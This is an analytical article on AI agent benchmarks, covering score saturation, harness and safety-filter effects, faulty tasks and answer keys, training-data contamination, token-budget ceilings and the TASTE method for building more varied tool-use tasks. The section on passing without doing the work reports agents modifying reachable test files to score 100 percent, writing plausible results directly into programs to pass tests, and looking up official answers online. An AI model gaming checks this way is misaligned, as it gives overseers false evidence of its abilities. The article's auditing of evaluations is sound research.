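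Fable 5 fell from 83.8 percent on version 2.1 to 33.8 percent on version 3.0 in the team's own runs, and Opus 4.8 fell from 78.9 to 21.1 percent. The gap between them grew from 4.9 to 12.7 points. Among the six models with scores on both versions, the gap between the highest and lowest scores roughly doubled, from 9.2 to 19.5 points.

The ranking also changed. Grok 4.5 was second of the six models on version 2.1, slightly ahead of Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.6 Terra, but fell behind both on version 3.0. Some of that could be chance, because 74 tasks is a small sample. Even the 12.7-point gap between Fable 5 and Opus 4.8 is only about 1.75 times its standard error, treating the two models' errors as independent, which is just short of the usual threshold for statistical significance. Comparing the models task by task might well show whether the differences are real.

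The test Anthropic calls FrontierBench v0.1 is almost certainly the successor to Terminal-Bench 2.1 under another name, because the two have the same number of tasks and the same published scores for three models. Opus 5 scored 43.3 percent on it in July, about nine points above the best score on the Terminal-Bench page.

### Do newer benchmarks last less long?

Tool-use benchmarks seem to be used up quickly. Scores on SWE-bench Verified rose from 33.2 percent to 80.9 in 15 months, and scores on OSWorld rose from 12.2 to 85.4 in up to 24 months. Toolathlon scores went from 38.6 to 80.6 in nine months, and Terminal-Bench 2 scores from 59.3 to 88.0 in about seven.

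Part of the explanation is that scores on the newer tests started higher. The difference is smaller in points gained per month. Scores rose by about three points a month on SWE-bench Verified and OSWorld, and by between four and five on Toolathlon and Terminal-Bench 2. Scores do look to have risen somewhat faster on the later benchmarks, but four benchmarks, two of which had tasks that changed along the way, can't establish a general rule.

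These four tests were released over 19 months, yet the best scores on all of them passed 80 percent between November 2025 and July 2026. Neural Intelligence's *Claude Opus 4.5* reports a score of 66.3 percent for that model on OSWorld in November 2025, so desktop work passed 80 percent after code repair, though only by a few months. It looks as if one broad improvement in agents raised scores on code repair, desktop work, command-line jobs and office tasks together, so that models caught up with the later tests sooner after their release.

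Benchmarks for single function calls and customer service apparently saturated earlier. BFCL added multi-turn tasks in its third version, and the τ-bench series went through three versions in 21 months. New versions are only indirect evidence of saturation, since developers also release them to fix errors or add features like voice.

Scores are still low on tests that require many things to be right at once. AutomationBench, made by the software company Zapier, puts an agent in a simulated company with 47 applications, and the agent passes a task only if every check on the final records succeeds. Opus 5 leads with 26.0 percent. On the Legal Agent Benchmark, made by the legal software company Harvey, a typical task has 56 criteria. Opus 5 met 93.74 percent of the individual criteria but met all of them on only 23.58 percent of tasks. Low scores on such tests come partly from strict grading,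 and they can hide work that was mostly correct.

### Better models, better harnesses or practice for the test

The best evidence that the models themselves improved comes from runs that kept the harness fixed. Anthropic ran the Terminal-Bench 3.0 tasks in mini-SWE-agent, a minimal harness. Opus 4.8 scored 18.7 percent, and Opus 5, released eight weeks later, scored 44.4 percent. The benchmark team's scores for the same models in other harnesses differed from Anthropic's by much less than that gap: 1.1 points for Opus 5, 2.4 for Opus 4.8 and 3.1 for GPT-5.6 Sol.

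A three-point change in score is still enough to change which model is ahead. GPT-5.6 Sol and Fable 5 were practically tied, at 34.4 and 33.8 percent, when each ran in its own developer's harness, but Sol led by 37.5 to 33.7 percent when both ran in mini-SWE-agent.

Harnesses have made a larger difference on other benchmarks. Anthropic reported 80.9 percent for Opus 4.5 on SWE-bench Verified, but the same model solved 76.8 percent in a common harness that offers only a command line, according to the programmer Simon Willison. A Princeton University results page, *Claude Opus 4.5 (November 2025)*, lists the model's score on CORE-Bench Hard as 42.2 percent with one harness and 33.3 percent with another. Using several agents at once can also raise a score. On BrowseComp, a test of finding obscure facts online, Mythos 5 scored 88.0 percent as a single agent and 93.3 percent as a team of agents.

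Safety filters affect scores too. Fable 5 and Mythos 5 are the same underlying model, but Fable has stronger safeguards. When these flag a request, the older Opus 4.8 answers instead. In Anthropic's runs of the Terminal-Bench 3.0 tasks, this happened in 26 percent of Fable's attempts, so Fable's score partly reflects Opus 4.8's performance. On version 2.1, Mythos 5 scored 88.0 percent and Fable 5 scored 84.3 percent, and the safeguards are a likely reason for the gap.

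Practice for the test is much harder to measure. Developers can train models on tasks that resemble a benchmark without including any of its questions, and Anthropic describes its training data only in general terms, as a mix of public, private and synthetic material. Hidden tests provide some evidence. On the private tasks that AutomationBench uses to rank models, Opus 5 scored 26.0 percent, up from 17.0 percent for Opus 4.8. Memorized answers can't explain that gain, but practice on similar workflows could.

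Results on the Legal Agent Benchmark show how easy it is to read too much into such comparisons. Opus 5 completed 23.58 percent of the public tasks but only 11.7 percent of a set that Harvey keeps hidden. However, it met slightly more of the individual criteria on the hidden set (94.1 percent against 93.74), whereas training on the public tasks should have raised its criterion score on those tasks too. The completion scores may differ for reasons unrelated to training, since Harvey ran the hidden set itself and Anthropic ran the public one with different tools.

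### Where the record breaks off

Developers often stop reporting a benchmark around the time it saturates, which leaves its last months undocumented. Anthropic's *System Card* (2025) for Opus 4.5 included WebArena, and the one for Opus 4.6 (February 2026) included τ²-Bench. The Opus 5 card has no section on either. It gives the SWE-bench Verified score in the text but omits it from the main comparison with other models, and R&D World's table has no SWE-bench Verified score for OpenAI's GPT-5.5. The top scores on that benchmark are therefore mostly Anthropic's measurements of its own models.

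A test that one group drops may stay in use elsewhere. *Behold Mythos!*, a June 2026 news item from DeepLearning.AI, mentions that the testing firm Artificial Analysis still included the phone-support part of τ²-Bench in its overall ranking of models.

Scores for the same model on the same test can differ. Opus 4.8 scored 82.7 percent on Terminal-Bench 2.1 according to Anthropic and 78.9 percent according to the benchmark team. On Toolathlon, Anthropic reported 79.9 percent for the same model, while the official leaderboard showed 76.2 percent. Anthropic traced the difference to 11 of the 324 official attempts, in which the harness recorded no agent activity and which the leaderboard counted as failures. Without those attempts, the two scores agreed to within the normal variation between runs. Counting them as failures lowered Opus 4.8's score by more points than separate the three best Claude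 models on the test.

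## Which ceilings and high scores are misleading?

Some benchmark faults lower scores, such as impossible tasks and tests that reject correct work. Others raise scores by letting an agent pass without doing the work. Many benchmarks have both kinds.

### Tests that reject correct work

OpenAI released SWE-bench Verified in 2024 to correct problems in the original SWE-bench. It had three software engineers review each of 1,699 tasks from the original and kept 500. When progress on SWE-bench Verified slowed near 80 percent, OpenAI examined the remaining failures and described its findings in *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026).

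The audit covered 138 tasks that OpenAI's o3 model had not solved consistently in 64 runs. At least six engineers reviewed each task, and another team rechecked any fault they reported. Of the 138 tasks, 59.4 percent had serious faults. In 35.5 percent, the tests accept only one particular way of writing the solution. For example, one task is to make a diagram-drawing program take account of type hints in Python code. Its tests import a function called `get_annotation`, a name that isn't in the description, so a working solution that uses another name fails. In another 18.8 percent, the tests check for things the description leaves out. One description covers a single bug in a mathematical function, but its tests come from a code change that fixed three. Another 5.1 percent had miscellaneous faults.

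The 82 faulty tasks make up 16.4 percent of the benchmark. If they had all been impossible, no model could have scored more than 83.6 percent, and in February 2026 the leading models seemed to be approaching that limit. But Claude Opus 5 scored 96.0 percent in July. It failed only about 20 tasks, so it must have passed at least 62 of the faulty ones. A model can sometimes infer an unstated requirement from the surrounding code, and may also have memorized the requirement from its training data.

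OpenAI stopped reporting SWE-bench Verified and recommended SWE-bench Pro instead. It withdrew that recommendation in *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*, after the best score on SWE-bench Pro's 731 public tasks had risen from 23.3 to 80.3 percent in eight months. An automated filter flagged 286 suspect tasks. Human engineers, five per task, judged 249 of them broken (34.1 percent of the benchmark), while a separate review by AI agents and a researcher found 200 (27.4 percent). OpenAI estimates that about 30 percent of the benchmark is broken. A model can still score 80 percent, partly because some of the faults make tasks easier to pass. For 9.4 percent of the benchmark, the engineers' most common complaint was that the tests check too little, so an incomplete fix can pass.

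### Wrong answer keys and changing websites

In τ-bench, the problem was often the answer key. Cuadron, Yu and colleagues (2025) checked every airline and retail task by hand for *SABER*. In one airline task, the policy allows compensation for a delay only if the customer changes or cancels the booking. The customer wants to do neither, yet the key requires a $150 certificate, so an agent that follows the policy fails. One retail key requires exchanging an item for an identical one, which the shop's rules forbid. Other keys accept only one of several valid outcomes, such as a booking with no checked bags when one with three free bags would also follow the policy.

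Cuadron and colleagues estimate that such errors capped scores at roughly 70 percent on the airline tasks and 92 percent on the retail tasks. They also found that 31 of the 50 airline instructions and 53 of the 115 retail instructions were too vague. For instance, a customer asks to pay with "the credit card" but has two on file, and the answer key accepts only one. They corrected the answer keys, added the missing details to the instructions and released the result as τ-Bench Verified. The table shows average scores over three runs for three models from 2025.

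| Model | Airline, original | Airline, corrected | Retail, original | Retail, corrected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 45.3% | 78.9% | 77.1% | 81.4% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 51.3% | 72.1% | 73.3% | 82.3% |
| Qwen3-Thinking-235B | 49.3% | 58.5% | 64.3% | 66.9% |

GPT-5 came last of the three models on the original airline tasks but first on the corrected ones. The gap between the highest and lowest scores grew from no more than six points, or about three tasks, to 20 points. The near-tie on the original tasks was largely an effect of their answer keys. Some of the rise in scores also comes from the fuller instructions in the corrected tasks, which leave the agent less to guess.

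Princeton University's HAL leaderboard now offers both a full and a reduced airline set. *τ-bench (airline, original)* lists known faults in 24 of the 50 tasks, and the best accuracy there is 58.8 percent. On the 26 tasks that remain in *τ-bench (airline, clean)*, the best is 83.1 percent. An agent that passed all of those 26 tasks and no others would score only 52 percent on the full set, so here too agents pass some of the faulty tasks.

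The simulated customer can also cause a failure. If it ends the conversation before confirming a booking, the database stays unchanged and the agent fails, even if the agent did everything right. Barres and colleagues knew of such errors when they built τ²-Bench, and they let reviewers correct the simulated customer while checking tasks so that conversations could finish.

A task that works at release can also break later. OSWorld's browser tasks use live websites, and its scoring scripts check for particular elements on the page. Zhu, Jin and colleagues (2025) found in *Establishing Best Practices for Building Rigorous Agentic Benchmarks* that website redesigns had broken 13 of the 46 Chrome tasks, lowering the score of the agent they tested by 28 points. Some of GAIA's answers were correct when written, but the online information has since changed. *GAIA-Verified*, a corrected edition,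 classes 27 of the 165 public tasks as defective, dropping 18 and correcting the answers to the other nine.

Agents can also fail because of the software around the task. Kapoor, Stroebl and colleagues (2026), in *Holistic Agent Leaderboard*, ran nine models on nine benchmarks, for a total of 21,730 attempts. They then used a language model to search 1,634 logs from three of the benchmarks for problems, and checked a sample of its findings by hand. In roughly 40 percent of failed tasks, the agent had run into at least one obstacle, such as a crashing browser or a missing file. Some of those agents would have failed anyway, so such obstacles caused at most that share of the failures.

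### Passing without doing the work

In some τ-bench tasks, the agent should refuse the user's request, such as a request to change a non-refundable ticket. The correct final state is then the same as the starting state, so an agent that sends empty replies will pass. Zhu and colleagues found that 38 percent of the airline tasks and 6 percent of the retail tasks were like this. An agent that did nothing therefore scored higher on the airline tasks (38 percent) than an agent using GPT-4o (35 percent).

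A good agent deserves to pass the airline tasks that call for a refusal, because it would look up the booking before declining the request. Its score is therefore not 38 points too high. An agent that makes a forbidden change fails these tasks, but one that does no work at all passes them, so a low score on the airline set is very weak evidence of ability.

Zhu and colleagues wrote a checklist to help developers find such problems. It covers whether only an agent with the relevant skill can solve a task (*task validity*), whether a passing score means the task was done (*outcome validity*), and whether the developers report known weaknesses. Of ten popular agent benchmarks, seven fell short on task validity, seven on outcome validity and all ten on reporting. KernelBench, which tests code for graphics processors, varied the numbers in its test inputs but not the inputs' shape or memory layout,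 so it overstated the rate of correct programs by about 31 percentage points. In WebArena, loose text matching and an unchecked model judge added 1.4 to 5.2 percentage points to scores.

The do-nothing problem persists after several rounds of repairs to τ-bench. In *Veritas*, Zhang, Bai and colleagues (November 2026) tested the official scoring of 146 airline and banking tasks from the τ² series. They made flawed versions of each task's correct solution by removing one step or changing one value, then checked whether the scoring detected the errors. On 89 tasks, it detected every flawed version. On another 33, it missed at least one and detected 53 percent on average. The other 24, all airline tasks, require no change to the database, and on 23 of these an agent that does nothing gets full marks.

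Some newer benchmarks also have weak checks. Zhang and colleagues consider DeepSWE's hand-written tests the strongest they examined, but on 36 of 106 tasks an incomplete solution gets full marks. In Terminal-Bench 4.0, they found wrong outputs that pass on 6 of the 33 tasks whose reference solutions they could run successfully.

Model judges sometimes reject correct answers and accept wrong ones. When Zhang and colleagues gave the MCP-Atlas judge the reference answers, it accepted them in full on only 475 of 500 tasks. When they submitted identical input twice, its verdict changed on 72 tasks. Its instructions allow numbers to be off by up to 5 percent, yet it rejected answers that were 4 percent off on 100 tasks and accepted answers that were 6 percent off on 40. Any MCP-Atlas score, including the 85.8 percent that led in July, reflects some of these errors, and a small lead may be due to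 them.

A more serious weakness is a scoring system that the agent can alter. In SWE-Lancer, a set of paid freelance programming jobs, the agent could reach the files containing the tests, and Zhu and colleagues showed that it could score 100 percent without completing any of the jobs. According to Zhang and colleagues, another team did the same on SWE-bench Verified, SWE-bench Pro and Terminal-Bench, because the official tests ran in a place that the agent's work could modify. These were deliberate attacks by researchers and don't show that any published score depended on such a trick, but someone has to read the logs before trusting a surprisingly high score.

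Kapoor and colleagues' logs show agents taking shortcuts that nobody had asked them to take. On AssistantBench, some agents guessed from common patterns when they were supposed to search, which raised their scores. On two science benchmarks, agents wrote plausible results directly into their programs to pass the tests. In the same search of the logs, the researchers found that a ready-made agent distributed with τ-bench had real test tasks among the examples in its prompt. They had not noticed this when they paid for the runs, and they had to discard that agent's results.

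### Answers from training data and the web

A model's training data may also have included the answers. SWE-bench Verified's problems and solutions come from public code repositories, which AI developers use for training. OpenAI first suspected a problem when GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that the company had judged almost impossible. One of these tasks requires a parameter named `edit_only`, which the description does not clearly ask for. GPT-5.2's written reasoning mentioned that the Django web framework had added a parameter of that name around version 4.1.

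OpenAI then had GPT-5 question three models (GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash) about every task, for up to 15 turns each, to see what task details they would output. All three could reproduce the original fix, or exact details of the problem statement, for some tasks. Given only the ID number of one task, Gemini reproduced exact details of both its description and its fix. GPT-5 had access to the answers and could have leaked them, so OpenAI used another model to check the strongest cases for hints.

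This is good evidence that all three models had trained on some of the tasks. It is weaker evidence for OpenAI's conclusion that higher scores increasingly reflect exposure to the benchmark, because OpenAI does not estimate how many points exposure adds. Memory probably helps most on the faulty tasks, where it can supply a requirement that the description omits. If so, it may explain part of the lead of the models that passed at least 62 of the 82 faulty tasks.

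An agent with web access can also look up the answer. Kapoor and colleagues found eight cases on AssistantBench in which an agent came across the official answer online, either in the published dataset or in a research paper. That is too few to have changed the scores much, but agents that search better will find such pages more often.

### A worked example

Suppose a benchmark has 100 tasks, of which 8 are unsolvable and 5 pass whatever the agent does. The other 87 are sound. If an agent passes a share q of the sound tasks, its score in percent is:

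score = 5 + 87q

The lowest possible score is therefore 5 percent, and the highest is 92.

| Success on sound tasks | Observed score |
|---|---|
| 0% | 5.0% |
| 38.5% | 38.5% |
| 80% | 74.6% |
| 95% | 87.7% |
| 99% | 91.1% |
| 100% | 92.0% |

The two faults cancel out only at 38.5 percent, so agents below that score look better than they are and agents above it look worse.

Near the top, scores understate how much agents differ in their failure rates. If one agent passes 99 percent of sound tasks and another passes 95 percent, the second fails five times as often on those tasks, which matters a great deal to a company that has to fix its mistakes. But their benchmark scores are 91.1 and 87.7 percent, so the second agent appears to fail only about 1.4 times as often.

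Faulty tasks can also reverse the ranking. If the weaker agent passes half of the "unsolvable" tasks because it has memorized what their tests require, it gains four points and moves ahead of the better agent with 91.7 percent. Dropping the 13 faulty tasks would restore the right order, but with 87 tasks left, a lead of three or four tasks could still be luck.

### How many tasks are faulty?

The assumption of 13 faulty tasks in 100 is, if anything, low. OpenAI's audit found faults in at least 16.4 percent of SWE-bench Verified tasks, and *GAIA-Verified* reports the same percentage for GAIA. *τ-Emotion-Bench* (2026), which adds upset customers to τ-bench-style tests, reports that 101 of its 580 tasks (17.4 percent) needed correcting before release.

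Automated audits can check far more tasks. *Automated Benchmark Auditing for AI Agents and Large Language Models* (Wang, Bianchi and colleagues, 2026) used Claude Opus 4.7 to inspect 34,285 tasks from 168 benchmarks. Claude reported major faults in 25.7 percent of all tasks and in 20.6 percent of those involving agents or tools. Removing the tasks with reported faults raised average scores by 9.9 percent on SWE-bench Verified and 9.6 percent on Terminal-Bench 2, and changed how some models ranked. *Who Guards the Benchmarks?* (Tu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) used a similar method on ScienceAgentBench, whose developers confirmed 12 of the faults.

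Wang and colleagues' percentages are rough estimates because AI auditors make mistakes. Their system, running on the older Opus 4.6, found 14 of the 21 faults that Terminal-Bench 2's maintainers had independently repaired, or 17 counting partial matches. They checked 11 of its additional findings by hand, and 8 were fully correct. Zhang and colleagues had a second model try to refute their auditor's findings on Agents' Last Exam, a set of professional tasks, and it rejected all but 158 of 715. Most of the rejected findings described intended behavior or exaggerated a minor problem.

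Audits also differ on whether scoring is more often too strict or too lenient. In SWE-bench Verified, OpenAI found mostly tests that were too strict. On Agents' Last Exam, 91 of the 158 surviving findings involved scoring that was too lenient, and 29 involved scoring that was too strict. Much of the difference probably comes from which tasks the auditors examined. OpenAI started from tasks that a model kept failing, where overly strict tests show up, so it would have missed most tests that accept bad work. Repairing only failed tasks can therefore raise a benchmark's ceiling while leaving its scores inflated.

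### Plateaus caused by token limits

Even a benchmark with no faulty tasks can produce a false ceiling if it limits how many *tokens* (the word fragments a model reads and writes) an agent may use on a task. Evaluators usually set such a limit to keep costs down and make comparisons fairer. If 15 percent of the tasks take more tokens than the limit allows, scores will level off at 85 percent. Even a more capable model can then score higher only by solving some of the remaining tasks with fewer tokens.

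The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) measured this effect in July 2026 by varying the token budget in the runs described in *More compute, more capability*. On AISI's short cybersecurity tasks, success rose steadily with the budget, and agents solved about 8 percent of the tasks only with budgets of at least 10 million tokens. Raising the budget from 1 million to 10 million tokens improved results on Terminal-Bench 2.0 and SWE-bench Pro by about 25 percent. On Terminal-Bench, scores were still rising at ten times the budget that public evaluations typically report.

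The limit affects long tasks most. Across 289 cybersecurity and software tasks, the fewest tokens that any agent needed rose roughly in line with the time a skilled person would take. An agent needs thousands of tokens for work that takes a person a minute, millions for an hour's work, and billions for a week's work. In one simulated network attack, which AISI estimates would take an expert about 20 hours, no model succeeded with a budget under 30 million tokens.

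AISI also estimated the task length at which the best models succeed 80 percent of the time. It was about 2 hours with a budget of 2.5 million tokens per task and about 14 hours with 50 million. The longer figure is uncertain because, according to AISI, the set contains only six tasks of eight hours or more. Progress also appeared faster at the higher limit, where the trend for models released over the previous year was about 60 percent steeper. The Decoder's *UK's AI Security Institute finds standard benchmarks systematically underestimate what AI agents* gives the doubling time as 40 to 50 days at 50 million tokens and 67 to 91 days at 2.5 million.

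More tokens don't always help. Kapoor and colleagues compared low and high reasoning settings in 36 combinations of model, harness and benchmark, and the higher setting gave the same or lower accuracy in 21 of them. They tested models from 2025 or earlier, and a reasoning setting differs from a token limit on the whole task. But AISI also found that older models soon stopped benefiting from extra tokens, because they lost track of what they had done or couldn't recover from mistakes. Since November 2025, newer models have benefited from token budgets 10 to 50 times larger in cybersecurity tests. A token limit that had no effect on older models' scores can therefore lower the scores of newer ones.

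A simple check is to raise the token limit and see whether the score changes. On HealthBench, a test of medical conversations, every model in AISI's study leveled off within its usual budget, so a shortage of tokens doesn't explain that plateau. AISI suggests that extra tokens help most when an agent can check its own work, for example by running code, and help little when it gets no useful feedback. Some of the gain from a larger budget may also come from extra attempts, as with pass@k.

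Removing the token limit can create the opposite problem. AISI keeps a limit of 2.5 million tokens in its regular cybersecurity tests because, without it, the best models succeed too often for AISI to calculate the length of task they can handle.

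## How much of tool use, and of real work, do the tasks cover?

Even with sound tasks and a generous token limit, a benchmark tests an agent only on what its tasks contain. Those tasks may repeat a few routines, such as looking up an order and refunding it, or they may all come from one line of work. A benchmark can have either gap without the other. For example, a thousand customer-service tasks could combine the available tools in every sensible way without showing whether the agent can do accounting, while tasks from fifty professions could all need the same search-and-write routine.

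### Why counting tools or tasks doesn't measure coverage

Developers often describe a benchmark's breadth by counting its tools or applications. MCP-AgentBench offers 188 tools, and Toolathlon offers 604 in 32 applications. These counts measure how many tools the agent could use, but not how the tasks combine them. Keren and colleagues made a new version of τ²-Bench's airline, retail and phone-support tasks with the same tools as the original, but the new airline tasks call for 133 different pairs of consecutive tools, compared with 20 in the original.

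The number of tasks is no better a guide to coverage. Wang, Vijayvargiya and colleagues (2026), in *How Well Does Agent Development Reflect Real-World Work?*, compared agent benchmarks with the US labor market. WebShop, a simulated online store, has 12,251 tasks, which involve 5 of 41 types of work activity. The 220 tasks the study used from GDPval, OpenAI's collection of professional assignments, involve 24. *Frontier AI performance across the business disciplines* (2026) also reports narrow coverage despite many items, in a test built from business cases. The test's 114 items for economists involve 2 of the 10 work activities relevant to that job, and its 117 items for purchasing coordinators involve 1 of 10.

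### Three measures of variety in tool use

To measure variety, Keren and colleagues ignore a task's customer, dates and wording and keep only its *tool sequence*, the ordered list of tools in the reference solution. Suppose a small airline benchmark has four tasks of three calls each. In a repetitive version, every task looks up the customer, looks up the reservation and cancels it. A varied version might look like this:

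1. look up customer → look up reservation → cancel reservation
2. look up customer → search flights → book reservation
3. look up reservation → search flights → change flights
4. look up customer → look up reservation → change bags

The *type-token ratio* is the number of distinct runs of consecutive tools divided by the total number of runs. Each task here has two pairs of consecutive tools, so each version has eight pairs. The repetitive version has only 2 distinct pairs, for a ratio of 0.25. The varied version has 7, for a ratio of 0.875, because only one pair (look up customer, look up reservation) occurs twice. Keren and colleagues average the ratio over runs of two to six tools.

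*Edit distance* is the smallest number of insertions, deletions and replacements that turns one sequence into another. In the *weighted edit distance*, replacing a tool with a similar one counts as less than a full change. A replacement counts as 0.33 if the two tools are of the same type and their names start with the same verb, like changing flights and changing bags. Otherwise, it counts as 0.66 if both tools only read data or both write it. Any other change counts as 1. The distance from the first varied task to the fourth is 0.66, because a baggage change replaces a cancellation.

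*Tool-frequency entropy* measures how evenly the tasks use the tools. If tool i makes up a share pᵢ of all calls, then:

entropy = −Σ pᵢ log₂ pᵢ

Entropy is zero if every call uses the same tool and highest if all tools are used equally often. Dividing it by the logarithm of the number of available tools gives a value from 0 to 1. The table assumes that the agent has seven tools, the number that the varied version uses.

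| Measure | Repetitive tasks | Varied tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Type-token ratio (pairs) | 0.25 | 0.875 |
| Average weighted edit distance | 0 | 1.21 |
| Tool-frequency entropy | 1.58 bits | 2.63 bits |
| Entropy on a 0–1 scale | 0.56 | 0.94 |

None of these measures distinguishes a sensible sequence from a senseless one. Tools picked at random would have a very high type-token ratio, since long random sequences rarely repeat. Edit distance also tends to grow with sequence length, because longer sequences have more to change.

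### How TASTE builds a task backwards

Benchmark authors usually write a customer's story and then work out which tool calls would solve the customer's problem. Keren and colleagues' method, TASTE, starts with a sequence of tool calls and generates a story to fit it.

A simple statistical model proposes sequences one tool at a time, looking only at the previous two tools. Gemini-3-Flash then judges whether each sequence could plausibly occur in a real conversation under the company's rules. The program keeps separate counts for plausible and implausible sequences. After any two tools, the probability that it proposes tool t next is proportional to:

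( S⁺(t) / S⁻(t) )^T

Here S⁺(t) is how often t came next in the plausible sequences, as a share of all continuations, and S⁻(t) is the same share for the implausible ones. A small constant added to each count prevents division by zero. The exponent T falls from 3 towards 1 over 3,000 attempts, so the model at first strongly favours continuations that have worked and later selects others more often. Changing a reservation right after cancelling it, for instance, is a strong sign of an implausible sequence, and the model learns to avoid it. On the airline tools, random selection produced a plausible sequence 6.7 percent of the time, compared with 86.7 percent for the trained model.

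The program then draws 2,000 different sequences, groups similar ones by weighted edit distance and keeps the most central sequence from each group. It forms 50 groups for the airline and 114 each for retail and phone support, to match the sizes of the original sets. If a central sequence fails another plausibility check, the program replaces it with the nearest acceptable one in its group.

Gemini-3-Flash turns each selected sequence into a *base task* by writing the customer's instructions and the database records. The customer in a base task cooperates and spells out every request. Software checks that the records exist and the reference calls run. An agent then attempts the task with hints that list the correct calls in shuffled order, with some arguments hidden. If the agent succeeds, the task is solvable.

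Keren and colleagues tested this solvability check on older tasks already sorted into sound and faulty. It rejected all eight faulty airline tasks and, judging by the published accuracy figures, about seven of the nine faulty retail tasks. It also rejected 25 percent of the sound airline tasks and 17 percent of the sound retail tasks, which may bias the final set towards tasks that Gemini finds easier. The researchers also examined the 15 finished tasks that no agent had solved and found all of them valid.

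In the last stage, Gemini-3-Pro makes the tasks harder without changing their tool sequences. It can add decoy records, such as a full flight on the right route, or make the customer vague, mistaken or pushy. In one base task, a Gold member gives his reservation numbers when asked, pays with a card on file and requests $50 for a delay. In the harder version, he won't give the numbers, insists on a MasterCard that isn't in his profile, claims Platinum status and demands $150. The finished benchmark, τᶜ-Bench, has 278 tasks and cost $725 to generate.

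### How much broader are the new tasks?

The table compares the reference solutions in τᶜ-Bench with those in a corrected edition of τ²-Bench. The phone-support figures include only tool calls that change something.

| Measure | Airline | Retail | Phone support |
|---|---|---|---|
| Distinct sequences | 30 → 50 (of 50) | 75 → 114 (of 114) | 94 → 114 (of 114) |
| Type-token ratio | 0.37 → 0.78 | 0.39 → 0.65 | 0.38 → 0.71 |
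| Weighted edit distance | 3.76 → 8.42 | 4.89 → 7.07 | 4.32 → 5.50 |
| Entropy on a 0–1 scale | 0.68 → 0.92 | 0.83 → 0.86 | 0.71 → 0.80 |
| Average number of calls | 2.8 → 11.4 | 4.8 → 10.7 | 4.5 → 6.5 |

The original airline set had 50 tasks but only 30 different tool sequences, so many tasks repeated the same procedures with new names and dates. The type-token ratio for airline tasks rose by 111 percent.

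The edit distance on the airline tasks rose by 124 percent, but much of that increase came from longer solutions. The average airline solution became four times as long, and the edit distance divided by the average number of calls fell from 1.32 to 0.74. This ratio also fell in the other two domains.

A comparison at equal lengths supports the same reading. Keren and colleagues had GPT-6 Luna write 100 airline sequences directly and compared them with 100 from TASTE. The type-token ratio was much higher for TASTE (0.84 against 0.49), but the edit distances were close (3.51 and 3.34), and GPT-6 Luna's sequences used the tools slightly more evenly. TASTE's advantage seems to be less repetition. Nobody checked either set for plausibility.

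### What caused the fall in scores?

Keren and colleagues highlight Gemini-3-Flash's fall from 82–94 percent on the older tasks to 28–61 percent on the new ones. The 28 percent is a pass^3 score on the new airline tasks, and the pass^3 score on the old airline tasks was 68 percent. On single attempts, with GPT-5.2 simulating the customer both times, Gemini-3-Flash fell from 82 to 56 percent on airline tasks, 87 to 55 on retail and 94 to 61 on phone support.

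With Gemini-3-Flash playing the customer, the order of the agents changed too. All three models in the table have since been superseded.

| Agent | Airline | Retail | Phone support |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 72% → 64% | 67% → 54% | 81% → 72% |
| Gemini-3-Flash | 72% → 34% | 88% → 44% | 90% → 55% |
| GPT-5.2 | 57% → 49% | 92% → 59% | 55% → 44% |

Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini-3-Flash tied on the old airline tasks but scored 30 points apart on the new ones. The old tasks had hidden this difference, but it may have little to do with unfamiliar combinations of tools.

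The new tasks differ from the old ones in variety, length and the behaviour of the customer. The base tasks help separate the effects of these differences, because each has the same tool sequence as its harder version. On airline and retail tasks, the hardening stage alone cut the success rates of two agents by 36 to 55 percent. With the same simulated customer, Gemini-3-Flash's success rate in those two domains fell by 50 to 53 percent from the old tasks to the new. Hardening could therefore account for most of that fall.

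Keren and colleagues also adapted TASTE to AppWorld, a benchmark in which agents write code to operate everyday apps.

| Agent | Original AppWorld tasks | Base tasks | Hardened tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 87.5% | 86% | 56% |
| Gemini-3-Flash | 75.0% | 84% | 50% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 79.2% | 84% | 60% |
| DeepSeek-3.1 | 41.7% | 84% | 54% |

New tool sequences alone didn't lower the scores here. Three of the four agents did better on the base tasks than on the originals, and the fourth did about equally well. DeepSeek-3.1 also scored higher on the hardened tasks than on the originals. The evidence is thin, with one run per agent and only 24 original tasks. The base tasks also have unusually clear instructions, which could hide some difficulty from the new sequences. A better-controlled test would compare agents on familiar and unfamiliar sequences of the same length, with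 equally clear requests.

τᶜ-Bench is good evidence that high scores on τ²-Bench don't carry over to longer jobs with difficult customers, but weak evidence that agents struggle with new combinations of tools. How far success rates fall also depends on which model makes the tasks harder. When GPT-5.2 did this, they fell by only 16 to 37 percent, and Keren and colleagues chose Gemini for the final benchmark because its versions were harder.

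### Are model-written tasks realistic?

Some of the stories seem contrived because they had to fit a sequence that came first. In one retail base task, the customer asks for the list of product categories, asks again later to make sure she missed nothing, and then asks a third time, claiming she accidentally closed the list. She has fourteen instructions in all, including a request to multiply $45.50 by three. A person could behave like this, but probably few do.

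The plausibility check doesn't rule such stories out. The model judges whether someone could construct a realistic scenario around a sequence, and it is instructed to lean towards accepting uncommon ones. Comparing the sequences with records of real customer-service calls would be a stronger test.

Making a benchmark more varied can also make it less realistic. Real customers probably make a few common requests most of the time. If so, a benchmark that repeats the common sequences better estimates how an agent would do on an ordinary day, while one in which every sequence differs is better for finding the agent's weak spots. A company that handles thousands of calls needs both kinds of information.

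Models can generate many tasks without covering much more of real work. *The Open Source Economic Index of AI Adoption and Capability* (Somerstep, Guha and colleagues, 2026) used almost 5,000 generated workplace scenarios involving over 1,000 tools, all derived from 130 job tasks in nine occupations. Kimi-K2.5 wrote the scenarios, simulated the customer and the tools, and was also the model tested. It made about 60 percent of the required tool calls correctly, but it is hard to know whether another model, or real software, would have given the same result.

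### Which jobs do the tasks come from?

Most studies of this question use O\*NET, a US Department of Labor database that describes about 1,000 occupations. It lists the tasks in each job and sorts them into 41 broad work activities, such as getting information or assisting and caring for others.

Wang and colleagues used it to map 43 agent benchmarks containing 72,342 tasks. They had GPT-5 read a sample of 10,288 tasks and assign each one to every matching kind of job and activity. Two people checked 90 of these assignments, and the agreement rate was about 90 percent.

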